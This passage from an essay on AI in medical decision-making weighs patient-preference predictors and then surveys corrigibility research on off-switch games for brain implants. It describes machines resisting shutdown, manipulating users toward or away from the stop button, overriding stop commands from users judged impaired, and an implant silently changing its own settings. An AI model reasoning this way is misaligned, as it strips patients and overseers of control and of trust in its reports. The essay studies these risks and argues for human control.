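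The National University of Singapore, where Earp works, reports a higher figure in *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, with 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. People may be drawn towards a suggestion they see before answering, so a strict test would record their answers first.

Any predictor's accuracy is also limited because people do not always give the same answer twice. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a project that built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Their actual accuracy was therefore below the 85% that Earp and colleagues suggest would easily beat most surrogates. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*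 (2026) describes another project whose simulations were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. If people in the interview project were equally consistent, its simulations would have been right about 70% of the time, much like a surrogate.

### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose doctors need to know which of 1,000 people want to be resuscitated if their hearts stop, and 633 do, the same share as in Switzerland. Two programs each predict 700 people's choices correctly, but one is biased towards resuscitation and the other against it. The programs' figures are invented, and the last column assumes that every resuscitation attempt would have succeeded, although many fail.

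| Rule that doctors follow | Correct decisions | Unwanted resuscitations | Unwanted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that leans towards resuscitation | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Program that leans against resuscitation | 700 | 50 | 250 |
| Resuscitate everyone | 633 | 367 | 0 |

Both programs are 70% accurate, but one causes five times as many unwanted deaths as the other. Resuscitating everyone is less accurate than either program, but it may be the best rule. It does less harm overall than the program that causes fewer unwanted deaths if an unwanted death is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unwanted resuscitation.

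Patients would not all weigh the two errors the same way. Someone who fears surviving with severe brain damage more than dying might prefer the program that leans against resuscitation. A doctor setting up a predictor should ask which mistake the patient would rather risk, which is easier than trying to predict every situation in advance. The same question matters for a defibrillator's shocks.

Hospitals will find it hard to count both errors. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports on a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, where a researcher named Ahmad plans to test predictions on patient data. Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. Patients who died because staff wrongly believed they would refuse treatment would never appear in the results, so a program biased toward predicting refusal would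 look safer than it was. The project's target is to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are.

### Whether a forecast can stand in for the patient's reasons

Critics of the original predictor object that a person's age or religion is not her reason for refusing a ventilator, so a forecast based on such facts could be correct and still fail to respect her as someone who makes her own decisions. Earp and colleagues reply that the personalised version would use her own words and choices. They also argue that we do not require relatives to know a patient's reasons. If a son remembers his mother saying she would never want a ventilator, doctors can act on it even if he doesn't know why.

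The son remembers something his mother said, whereas a predictor produces an answer she may never have given to a question she may never have considered. This objection to prediction is much weaker when the program can cite something the patient said. Earp and colleagues describe a program that finds an email from 1990 in which John, after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

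But John's family could read the email themselves. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if the patient's writings state a preference, nobody needs a prediction, and if they do not, a prediction based on them will not help much. This goes a little too far, since writings can reveal what someone cares about without naming a treatment. A family at a bedside also cannot read thirty years of email. Still, the argument suggests that a predictor may be most useful as a search tool that shows the family dated passages and lets them judge what the passages mean.

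Old messages also contain little about illnesses the writer had not yet had. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Earp and colleagues point out that advance directives and relatives' memories have the same weakness. But a relative can notice that the patient has come to enjoy a life she once dreaded, and give the old evidence less weight. A predictor can do this only if somebody gives it the new evidence and decides how much that evidence should count.

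Earp and colleagues also accept that a predictor should sometimes recommend something other than what the patient would have chosen. If fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip, they think the software should still recommend it because the drip fits her deeper values. But every test so far has compared predictions with the choices people say they would make, so none measures how well a predictor does this. Somebody would also have to decide which of her wishes came from fear and which from her values, and a developer who has never met her is badly placed to do that.

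### Trusting a person instead of a prediction

Choosing a surrogate expresses a preference. A woman may name her husband because she trusts him, because she wants him to have a say, or because she does not want a stranger to decide, and she may know that he sometimes guesses wrong. Earp and colleagues respond with a survey in which only about 22% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know the patient's wishes. The survey shows that many people care about accuracy, but if the woman were among that 22%, doctors who replaced her husband with a program would be disregarding her wishes.

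Accuracy also does not give anyone the right to decide. Jeffrey Butler had made his wife, Valerie, his health-care proxy. A neighbour who would have scored better than her on a questionnaire about his wishes would still have had no authority over his pacemaker. A surrogate's authority comes from the patient's appointment or from the law, and others can question the surrogate and, if necessary, go to court. A patient could give a forecast some authority by writing in her advance directive that her surrogate should follow it, but that authority would come from the directive, not from the software's record of accuracy.

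In the BMJ post *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), the ethicist Annoni argues that delivering the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. Annoni would instead justify predictors on grounds such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving surrogates of some of the burden. A predictor could achieve these more modest aims without anyone claiming that it speaks for the patient.

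It is unclear whether the predictor would relieve surrogates. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that relatives and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow a predictor that worked well. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use it, and already have to explain themselves when they disagree with doctors. They add that a surprising forecast might lead relatives to notice that their own needs were influencing them.

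That might have helped Valerie Butler, who was worn out. But the cardiologist could also have cited a forecast that the patient wanted the pacemaker as another reason to refuse her. Hospitals could reduce the pressure on surrogates by asking for their view and their reasons before showing them the forecast. The software should also report how likely its forecast is to be correct, because language models can produce equally confident wording with or without good evidence.

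Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained mostly on white patients might therefore predict too many refusals for Black patients, and these mistakes would tend to cause deaths the patients did not want. Including ethnicity might correct the average but would make it harder for the model to identify a Black patient who did want to refuse. Developers should publish how often the model wrongly predicts refusal and how often it wrongly predicts acceptance for each group, since a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. Personal data may help, but there would be less of it for people who rarely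 write online or see a doctor.

### When the implant makes the forecast and acts on it

All these proposals assume that somebody reads the forecast before it takes effect. Suppose that Helen, the hospice patient with dementia, has a stimulator that can predict her wishes and change its own settings. She once wrote to a friend that she would rather think clearly than walk well. The software infers that she would want less stimulation and turns the current down. A nurse might have pointed out that Helen wrote this when she could still follow a conversation, but nobody asked the nurse, and nobody notices the change until Helen can no longer feed herself.

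The implant would also make far more predictions than a hospital program, which a surrogate might consult once about an operation. It could make one every minute. If it were wrong about what Helen valued, it would probably make the same mistake each time, so its errors would not average out over the day.

A surrogate using substituted judgment needs to know what Helen would have decided with capacity, and nobody has shown that a stimulator can read that from her brain. Brain signals could show that she was stiff, or perhaps distressed. That would be useful evidence of how she feels now, and more direct than old letters. Her consent to recording for treatment should not count as consent to using the recordings to predict her wishes.

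Some of the evidence would come from the device itself. Stimulation can alter what a person wants, so software that treated Helen's calm as approval might keep confirming the setting that made her calm. Similarly, a predictor trained on Maya's message history would learn partly from replies that a chatbot had suggested and she had accepted because they were close enough. Engineers could label each message with its source and each recording with the stimulation setting at the time, then test whether the prediction changed when they left out evidence the device had influenced.

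### Informing, breaking ties and deciding

A predictor that only informs a surrogate is the easiest to defend, but it adds less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 83% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 52% of the time, which is almost no reason to overrule the surrogate. In practice, both would often make the same mistake about patients with unusual wishes, so they would be right less than 83% of the time when they agree.

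Prediction software could help break ties. If S's husband and parents know her equally well and give opposite answers, their views cancel out, and a predictor that is right 70% of the time would help. It would need to be independent of them, so the husband could not have supplied most of its data. A forecast that is close to even should not be used to break the tie. S's relatives may also be arguing about whether it is ever right to withdraw tube feeding, which no forecast of her wishes can settle. For a decision as final as hers, a doctor, an ethics committee or a court should decide, using the forecast as evidence.

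A patient without a surrogate still needs someone with legal authority to decide, though even an imperfect prediction could give that person or a doctor useful information about the patient. When there is no time to find a surrogate, as with a defibrillator that must act within seconds, the patient and doctor can usually choose the rule beforehand, so the device doesn't have to guess what the patient would want.

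A predictor could still act alone in small matters. Helen could have agreed, while she had capacity, to let her stimulator choose between two settings that she had tried and found acceptable. Her nurse would need to see each change and be able to reverse it. If Helen showed signs of distress, the device should return to the previous setting, where that is safe, until someone has checked on her. The software should not be allowed to switch off a defibrillator's shocks, let a battery run down or continue stimulation against a patient's repeated resistance, however accurate its forecasts become.

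## Obeying a stop command from someone whose judgement is impaired

A stimulator that predicted Helen's wishes perfectly would still need a rule for what to do when someone told it to stop. AI researchers have studied such rules in simplified mathematical models, most of which have one machine and one human who knows what they want. Models in which the human makes mistakes are more relevant to implants, but their results are less reassuring.

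### What a corrigible machine has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for a corrigible machine. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the machine should repair the measure or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

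These conditions are hard to meet because a machine can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to reward a machine for stopping when someone presses its shutdown button. The machine does better by keeping people away from the button if the reward is too small, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by deliberately causing harm, if the reward is too large.

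Giving a device too small or too large a reward for stopping would be worse in a brain implant, because the implant can alter the mood of the person who holds the stop button. A learning stimulator might keep its user too contented to press the button if the reward were too small, or make her miserable until she pressed it if the reward were too large.

Soares and colleagues also examined a reward that the machine receives when someone presses the button. The reward equals what the machine would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed it. This removes the simplest reasons to interfere, but the machine then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It would not give up even a tiny amount of reward to make the systems it builds obey the button too. It might also arrange for the button to be pressed after a bad result. In one example, a machine scores 10 points if a coin lands heads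 and nothing if it lands tails. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its expected score rises from 5 to 10, because its calculation now leaves out tails. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

They also assumed that the programmers were the people to obey. An implant's programmers may work for its manufacturer and may never have met the person with the electrodes in her brain.

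### Act, switch off or ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means announcing its plan and waiting for the human either to allow it or to switch the machine off.

If the human judges well, deferring is never worse than the other two options, because the human lets good plans through and stops bad ones. The human's decision gives the machine information it lacked. If the machine is already certain whether its plan is good, deferring adds no information, and any chance of human error is a reason not to defer.

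Suppose a stimulator's software can apply a new setting that has a 70% chance of helping the user, which is worth 10 points, and a 30% chance of harming her, which is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the software acts alone, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, the average is 7 points, because that person will switch it off whenever the setting would harm her.

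Suppose the person deciding makes the wrong choice at a rate of *e*, whether the setting is good or bad. The good setting adds 7 × (1 − *e*) and the bad one subtracts 6 × *e*, so deferring is worth 7 − 13*e*. That is better than acting alone only if *e* is below about 0.46.

| Who decides | Error rate | Average result for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts alone | – | 1 |
| The software switches itself off | – | 0 |
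| Someone who never errs | 0 | 7 |
| A good surrogate | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| A surrogate who is right 68% of the time | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| An impaired user who is in effect guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The limit of 0.46 depends on how uncertain the software is. If it put the chance of a good result at 95%, acting alone would seem to be worth 8.5 points, and deferring would seem better only if the person erred less than about one time in ten. The good surrogate in the table would no longer qualify. Using a later version of the model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

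Designers can't solve this by making the software as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is too uncertain asks for help well but isn't very useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Giving the switch to someone else

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because a toddler could not tell if the car was driving badly. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The same distinction separates Jean-Dominique Bauby, who could decide but barely communicate, from Jeffrey Butler at the end of his life.

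In the original game, the human who benefits from the machine is also the one who can switch it off, but the calculation doesn't require them to be the same person. Deferring gives better results when the decision is good evidence of what is best for the user, whoever makes it. When the user can only guess, giving the switch to a good surrogate raises the average result from 0.5 to 4.4, while letting the machine act alone raises it only to 1. Impaired judgement is therefore a reason to find another human to hold the switch before giving the machine more freedom.

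The table may overestimate how accurate a good surrogate is. In studies of surrogate accuracy, relatives were right about 68% of the time, and at that rate deferring to them is worth 2.8 points. This is still better than letting the software act alone, but deferring to a somewhat confused user who erred 30% of the time would be worth slightly more, at 3.1 points. Some decline in a user's judgement is therefore not enough reason to take the switch away from her.

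The value of deferring to a user also depends on which mistakes she makes. An anxious user might stop half of the good settings but never let a bad one through. Deferring to her is worth 3.5 points, much more than acting alone. If a user approves everything, the result is the same as if the software had never asked. An elated user whose stimulator is making her manic may likewise never tell it to stop, so the device could obey all her commands and still harm her.

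The game also scores decisions only by their results, so it omits the basic medical principle that a competent patient may refuse treatment even if the refusal will probably turn out badly. English law protects unwise decisions, however often a person makes them. The calculation can help to choose who should decide once a user lacks capacity, but it can't show that she lacks it.

### A device that judges its own user

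The same arithmetic is more dangerous if the software estimates the user's error rate. Raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 would then give the software a reason to ignore her instead of obeying her, even though she has not changed and nobody else has examined her.

The software might even treat her command as evidence that she is impaired. Suppose, using invented figures, that it starts with a 10% chance that she is impaired. It assumes that an impaired user presses stop half the time at random, and that an unimpaired user presses it only when a setting is bad. If the software had put the chance of a good setting at 70% before she pressed stop, its estimate that she is impaired rises to 16%, and it should stop. If it had put the chance at 99%, the estimate rises to 85%, and carrying on seems to be worth about 5 points. Any system that reasons this way will treat disagreement as a sign of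 incapacity, especially when it is overconfident.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make a strong case for letting a machine disobey. They show that when a human makes mistakes, a robot that correctly learns the human's preferences from a series of orders can do better than one that follows each order literally. If the human makes more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it learns more slowly. In the long run, it obeys an order only when the ordered action is the best one available.

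This result depends on the robot having a good model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the models did much less harm and made the robots more obedient. A stimulator might track tremor and walking speed but have no measure of whether its user feels like herself. If she kept turning it down because it left her emotionally flat, each command would look like a mistake, since her walking had improved. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

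"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests a test in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often its own model would have led it to do the same thing. If the two rarely match, the robot keeps obeying. For an implant, this period would have to come while the user still had capacity, since a later mismatch could be due to either the user's illness or a bad model.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the test could fail. A robot that cannot distinguish two actions may score its own predictions as perfect while always carrying out the wrong one. If the human is ordering it to shut down, the robot could ignore the order permanently.

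Carey's main example is a simple programming error. A machine's description of what the human values has a 10% chance of containing a reversed sign. In half of those cases the machine ignores an order to stop and causes a loss of 50 points. This happens only 5% of the time, but averaged over all cases the loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the human could gain at best. The machine's uncertainty about the human's preferences doesn't help, because it doesn't extend to the part that is wrong. If programmers instead hard-wire the machine to obey the stop command, the human can expect 0.9 points.

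Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the software is badly wrong. Similarly, the magnet that suspends a defibrillator's shocks works without the software having to detect that the patient is dying. But hard-wiring is not enough for a more capable machine, which must also have no reason to damage or avoid the module. In another of Carey's games, the machine avoids the only situation in which the stop command would work.

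Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) points out that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring to people will teach it their actual preferences. The second problem is likely when the person pressing the button is delirious. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work showing that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. An implant has plenty of private information, because it records brain activity that the user cannot see. If a recording suggests that a seizure is coming, the device should warn the user and still obey if she turns it off.

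### A machine that always waits

Designers can prevent a device from ignoring a user it considers incapable by making sure its estimate of her judgement doesn't affect whether it obeys. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving a machine five goals in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and only then do its task well. The goals' weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in the off-switch game this machine always waits for the human, however poor the human's judgement is.

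In the worked example, such a machine would wait for the impaired user and score 0.5 points instead of 1. That is a small loss in exchange for a device that never decides for itself that its user's commands no longer count, and giving a surrogate control of the switch would gain back more than the half point.

But Nayebi also proves that a corrigible machine can do harm on average, and that a machine can do good on average without being corrigible. The proof that this design benefits the human needs two further assumptions, from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must be vigilant, asking the machine to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and stopping must not itself leave the human worse off. Someone who stops the machine more often than necessary, as the anxious user did, can still be vigilant. Someone who is manic, demented or unconscious often isn't vigilant, and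 stopping some implants leaves the user worse off.

Carey and Everitt note that this kind of control exists only between a machine and a particular human. A stimulator that was under proper control in March can therefore be out of control by June because its user has developed dementia, even though the device and its software are unchanged. Retesting the device would not reveal the problem.

Some implants, such as a defibrillator during ventricular fibrillation, also cannot wait for approval before every action. As with a seizure implant, the user has to approve a rule beforehand, and a stop command then withdraws that approval.

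### Who certifies incapacity

If authority moves from the user to a surrogate when she loses capacity, someone has to decide when she has lost it. The device is a poor choice because it would be deciding whether it has to obey her. It could report that she has slept three hours a night for a week or changed her settings forty times in one morning, but a person should assess whether she still has capacity.

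The person who certifies incapacity should also gain nothing from the result. A surrogate with that power could take control of the switch just by declaring the user incapable, and a manufacturer might favour whoever was more likely to leave the device on. The Dutch procedure for self-binding directives, which uses an independent psychiatrist and a judge, avoids both problems but can take weeks. A faster version for implants might let an independent doctor transfer a few reversible powers for a few days and require a court to review anything longer. The device would receive the new holder's name, the powers transferred and an end date, and return the powers to the user on that date unless someone renewed the order.

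The worked example gives some idea of how sure the doctor should be that the user lacks capacity before moving the switch to her brother. Suppose she errs 5% of the time if she has capacity and 50% if she doesn't, while her brother errs 32% of the time. Moving the switch to him loses 3.5 points if she has capacity and gains 2.3 if she lacks it, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that she lacks capacity is above 60%. If her brother erred only 20% of the time, the threshold would be 33%.

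The law should not copy this calculation. Under English law, the test is whether incapacity is more likely than not, regardless of who would decide in the person's place. If the standard depended on the surrogate's skill, people would lose their rights sooner if they had sensible relatives.

Certification differs from checking for an impostor, though software might treat the two alike. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidelines for Anthropic's model Claude under which the duty to support oversight lapses if the people giving instructions are not legitimate. That makes sense for a thief, or for an heir who tapes a magnet over a healthy man's defibrillator to disable it. But a manic user is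 still the person whose interests the device serves, and she may keep some powers after losing others.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* also notes that a developer, an operator and a user may all have claims on one system, and that ranking those claims is partly a question of governance. For implants, medicine has already settled some of that ranking. The manufacturer may know the most about the software, but it has no authority to decide whether a dying patient should keep receiving shocks.

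### Four ways to assign the stop command

The user could keep the authority to stop the device at all times, or that authority could pass to a surrogate, belong to a clinician, or be shared. Shared authority works very differently depending on whether everyone must agree to stop the device or any one person can stop it.

| Who can stop the device | During a seizure | During mania | When the patient is dying |
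|---|---|---|---|
| The user, always | Usually can't use it | Can pause the device, but may also prevent a pause she needs | Works until she is too ill to ask |
| A surrogate | Too slow | Works if the surrogate notices and has a controller | Works if the surrogate has the means, such as a magnet |
| A clinician | Too slow | Understands the device, but may not know what she would want | Has the equipment, but may be absent or object |
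| Several people, who must all agree | Too slow | One refusal keeps the device running | One refusal keeps the shocks on |
| Several people, any of whom can stop it | A mistaken stop may leave her unprotected | Allows a quick pause, but also misuse | Ends the shocks quickly, but can also stop a device she wants |

During a seizure, no one has time to use a stop command sensibly, and a jerking hand could press the button by accident. If the user presses stop while still confused after the seizure, the device could pause for a period she chose in advance, then prompt her to confirm that she wants it to stop. This would work for a responsive neurostimulator as long as the pause was short enough not to put her in much danger.

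A decision about a manic user can be made over days, so a surrogate and an independent doctor can both take part. If the user wants to stop stimulation that may be contributing to her mania, stopping it will often be the right treatment anyway. The problem is harder when the patient wants the device left alone, as in Mr Johnson's case. Once a doctor has certified that a user lacks capacity for this decision, she could still be allowed to pause the device but not to prevent someone else from pausing it. She should lose the ability to turn it up.

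That division would not suit everyone. A person with severe depression might press stop because she feels beyond help, and stopping could make her suicidal. Instead of stopping, her device could return to a lower setting that she and her doctor had tested, and alert her doctor and her surrogate. She should agree to this while she has capacity, because otherwise the device would keep running without her permission.

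If a dying patient has already asked for his defibrillator's shocks to be turned off, he could receive several more while a specialist, a surrogate and an ethics committee try to agree. One authorised person should be able to suspend the shocks immediately, as a nurse with a magnet can now. Turning them off permanently can wait for the patient or his surrogate to decide.

Adding an impaired user's vote to a good surrogate's can make decisions worse. In the worked example, if the two make mistakes independently, the average result is 2.2 points when either can stop the new setting and 2.7 when both must agree to stop it. The surrogate alone averages 4.4. The surrogate should still consider the user's objection, because it may show that she is in pain or frightened.

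Sharing authority works better when everyone involved judges fairly well and a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose the bad setting loses 100 points instead of 20. A surrogate who decides alone and errs one time in five then loses an average of 0.4 points. If a clinician with the same error rate can also stop the device, the average becomes a gain of about 3.3 points. The two would wrongly stop more good settings, which is acceptable if stopping does little harm.

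### When stopping is not safe

The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of zero. Soares and colleagues warned that defining a safe shutdown is itself difficult. If someone presses the button while a machine is putting up a building, it is unclear whether the machine should drop control of the cranes at once or spend days taking the building apart. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) gives the smaller example of a robot that is told to shut down while painting a car and might spill the paint if it stops immediately.

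Stopping an implant can itself cause serious harm. A pacemaker may be all that keeps a patient's heart beating, and stopping long-term deep brain stimulation can, in rare cases, bring on a fatal withdrawal syndrome. In the worked example, suppose stopping does the user 5 points of harm. Deferring is now worth 5.5 − 15*e*, so it beats acting alone only if *e* is below 0.30. The surrogate who errs 32% of the time is no longer accurate enough. If stopping does 20 points of harm, as much as the harmful setting, deferring is never better than acting alone, even if the human makes no mistakes.

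A machine could therefore escape control by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt include their condition that stopping be harmless to prevent this, since even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop a machine if doing so made everything worse. An implant may produce the same result unintentionally if the user's brain adapts to years of stimulation, so that each year she is less able to stop, although nobody has refused to let her.

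Designers can reduce the problem by offering several kinds of stop. The user might pause an adaptive algorithm and return to a fixed setting, lower the output over several days, or turn the device off with a doctor present. Designers should test these options while she has capacity, and again as her illness progresses. A stop command given in a crisis should move the device to the safest tested state, and a person should decide whether to go further.

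The fact that stopping a device would be fatal does not by itself justify keeping it running. Carey and Everitt's proof that their machine benefits its user assumes that stopping it is harmless, but a patient's right to refuse treatment does not depend on such a proof. A dying man may understand that he will not survive without his pacemaker and still want it off. His doctors should confirm that he or his surrogate has made the decision, and should have drugs ready for breathlessness and distress. If he is delirious and says "stop" once, they should wait long enough to find out what he means before turning it off. People should set the length of that wait in advance, because a device that could extend it might never stop.

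### Fiduciary duties for brain-interface AI

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) extend Nita Farahany's proposal to make companies act in their users' best interests, discussed earlier for speech implants, to brain foundation models. These models learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to new people and tasks. One of them, BrainWave, was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality into systems that connect these models to a brain-computer interface. Lawyers and doctors owe such duties because they hold power that their clients and patients cannot easily check.

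The case for these duties is strong because a user cannot see how software interprets her brain signals, and the software might influence a choice before she knows she is making one. The duty of loyalty would forbid a manufacturer from training an implant to discourage stop commands in order to keep earning money from each month of use. The duty of care would require the manufacturer to test the states in which a device can safely stop. The duty of confidentiality would limit who could see signs of mania in the recordings, so a user who wanted her husband to receive alerts would need to agree beforehand.

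The duties are less helpful when a user's commands seem to conflict with her interests. A device with a duty of loyalty might ignore a confused user for her own good, but it would then be judging her capacity after all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose enforcing the duties partly through a "guardian model", along with legislation and oversight bodies. If that model could overrule a stop command, either it or the device could prevent the user from stopping the device.

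Carey and Everitt count fiduciary AI among the systems that act on a person's values without necessarily waiting for instructions. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down whenever it should, so it looks loyal if judged only by results. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them worse off than if it were switched off. A system that follows instructions and keeps its user well informed does not have this flaw.

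The duty of loyalty would therefore be better placed on the company and the clinic, with the device given the simpler duty of obeying whoever holds the stop command. A court can remove a human guardian who abuses the role, and it can order a company to pay damages. An implant cannot pay damages, and removing it requires surgery on the person it has harmed.

### A code that requires models to accept shutdown

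Suppose an AI company's code of conduct put human control ahead of finishing a task. The company's models would have to accept shutdown, and let a job fail if they could finish it only by getting around the rules.

This ranking resembles Nayebi's, and it would prevent the worst outcome of the off-switch game, in which software overrides a person because it rates their judgement as poor. It is also easier to check than a requirement to act in someone's best interests, because an outsider can press the button and see whether the software stops.

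A code written for general AI models would need additions before it suited an implant. If most software lets a task fail, a report goes unfinished or an email isn't sent, but if a defibrillator does, its user may die. The implant's maker would have to specify whose command counts when the user lacks capacity, and which state the device enters when it stops. Helen's stimulator might return to a fixed setting that her neurologist had tested, while a dying man's defibrillator would turn off its shocks and keep pacing his heart.
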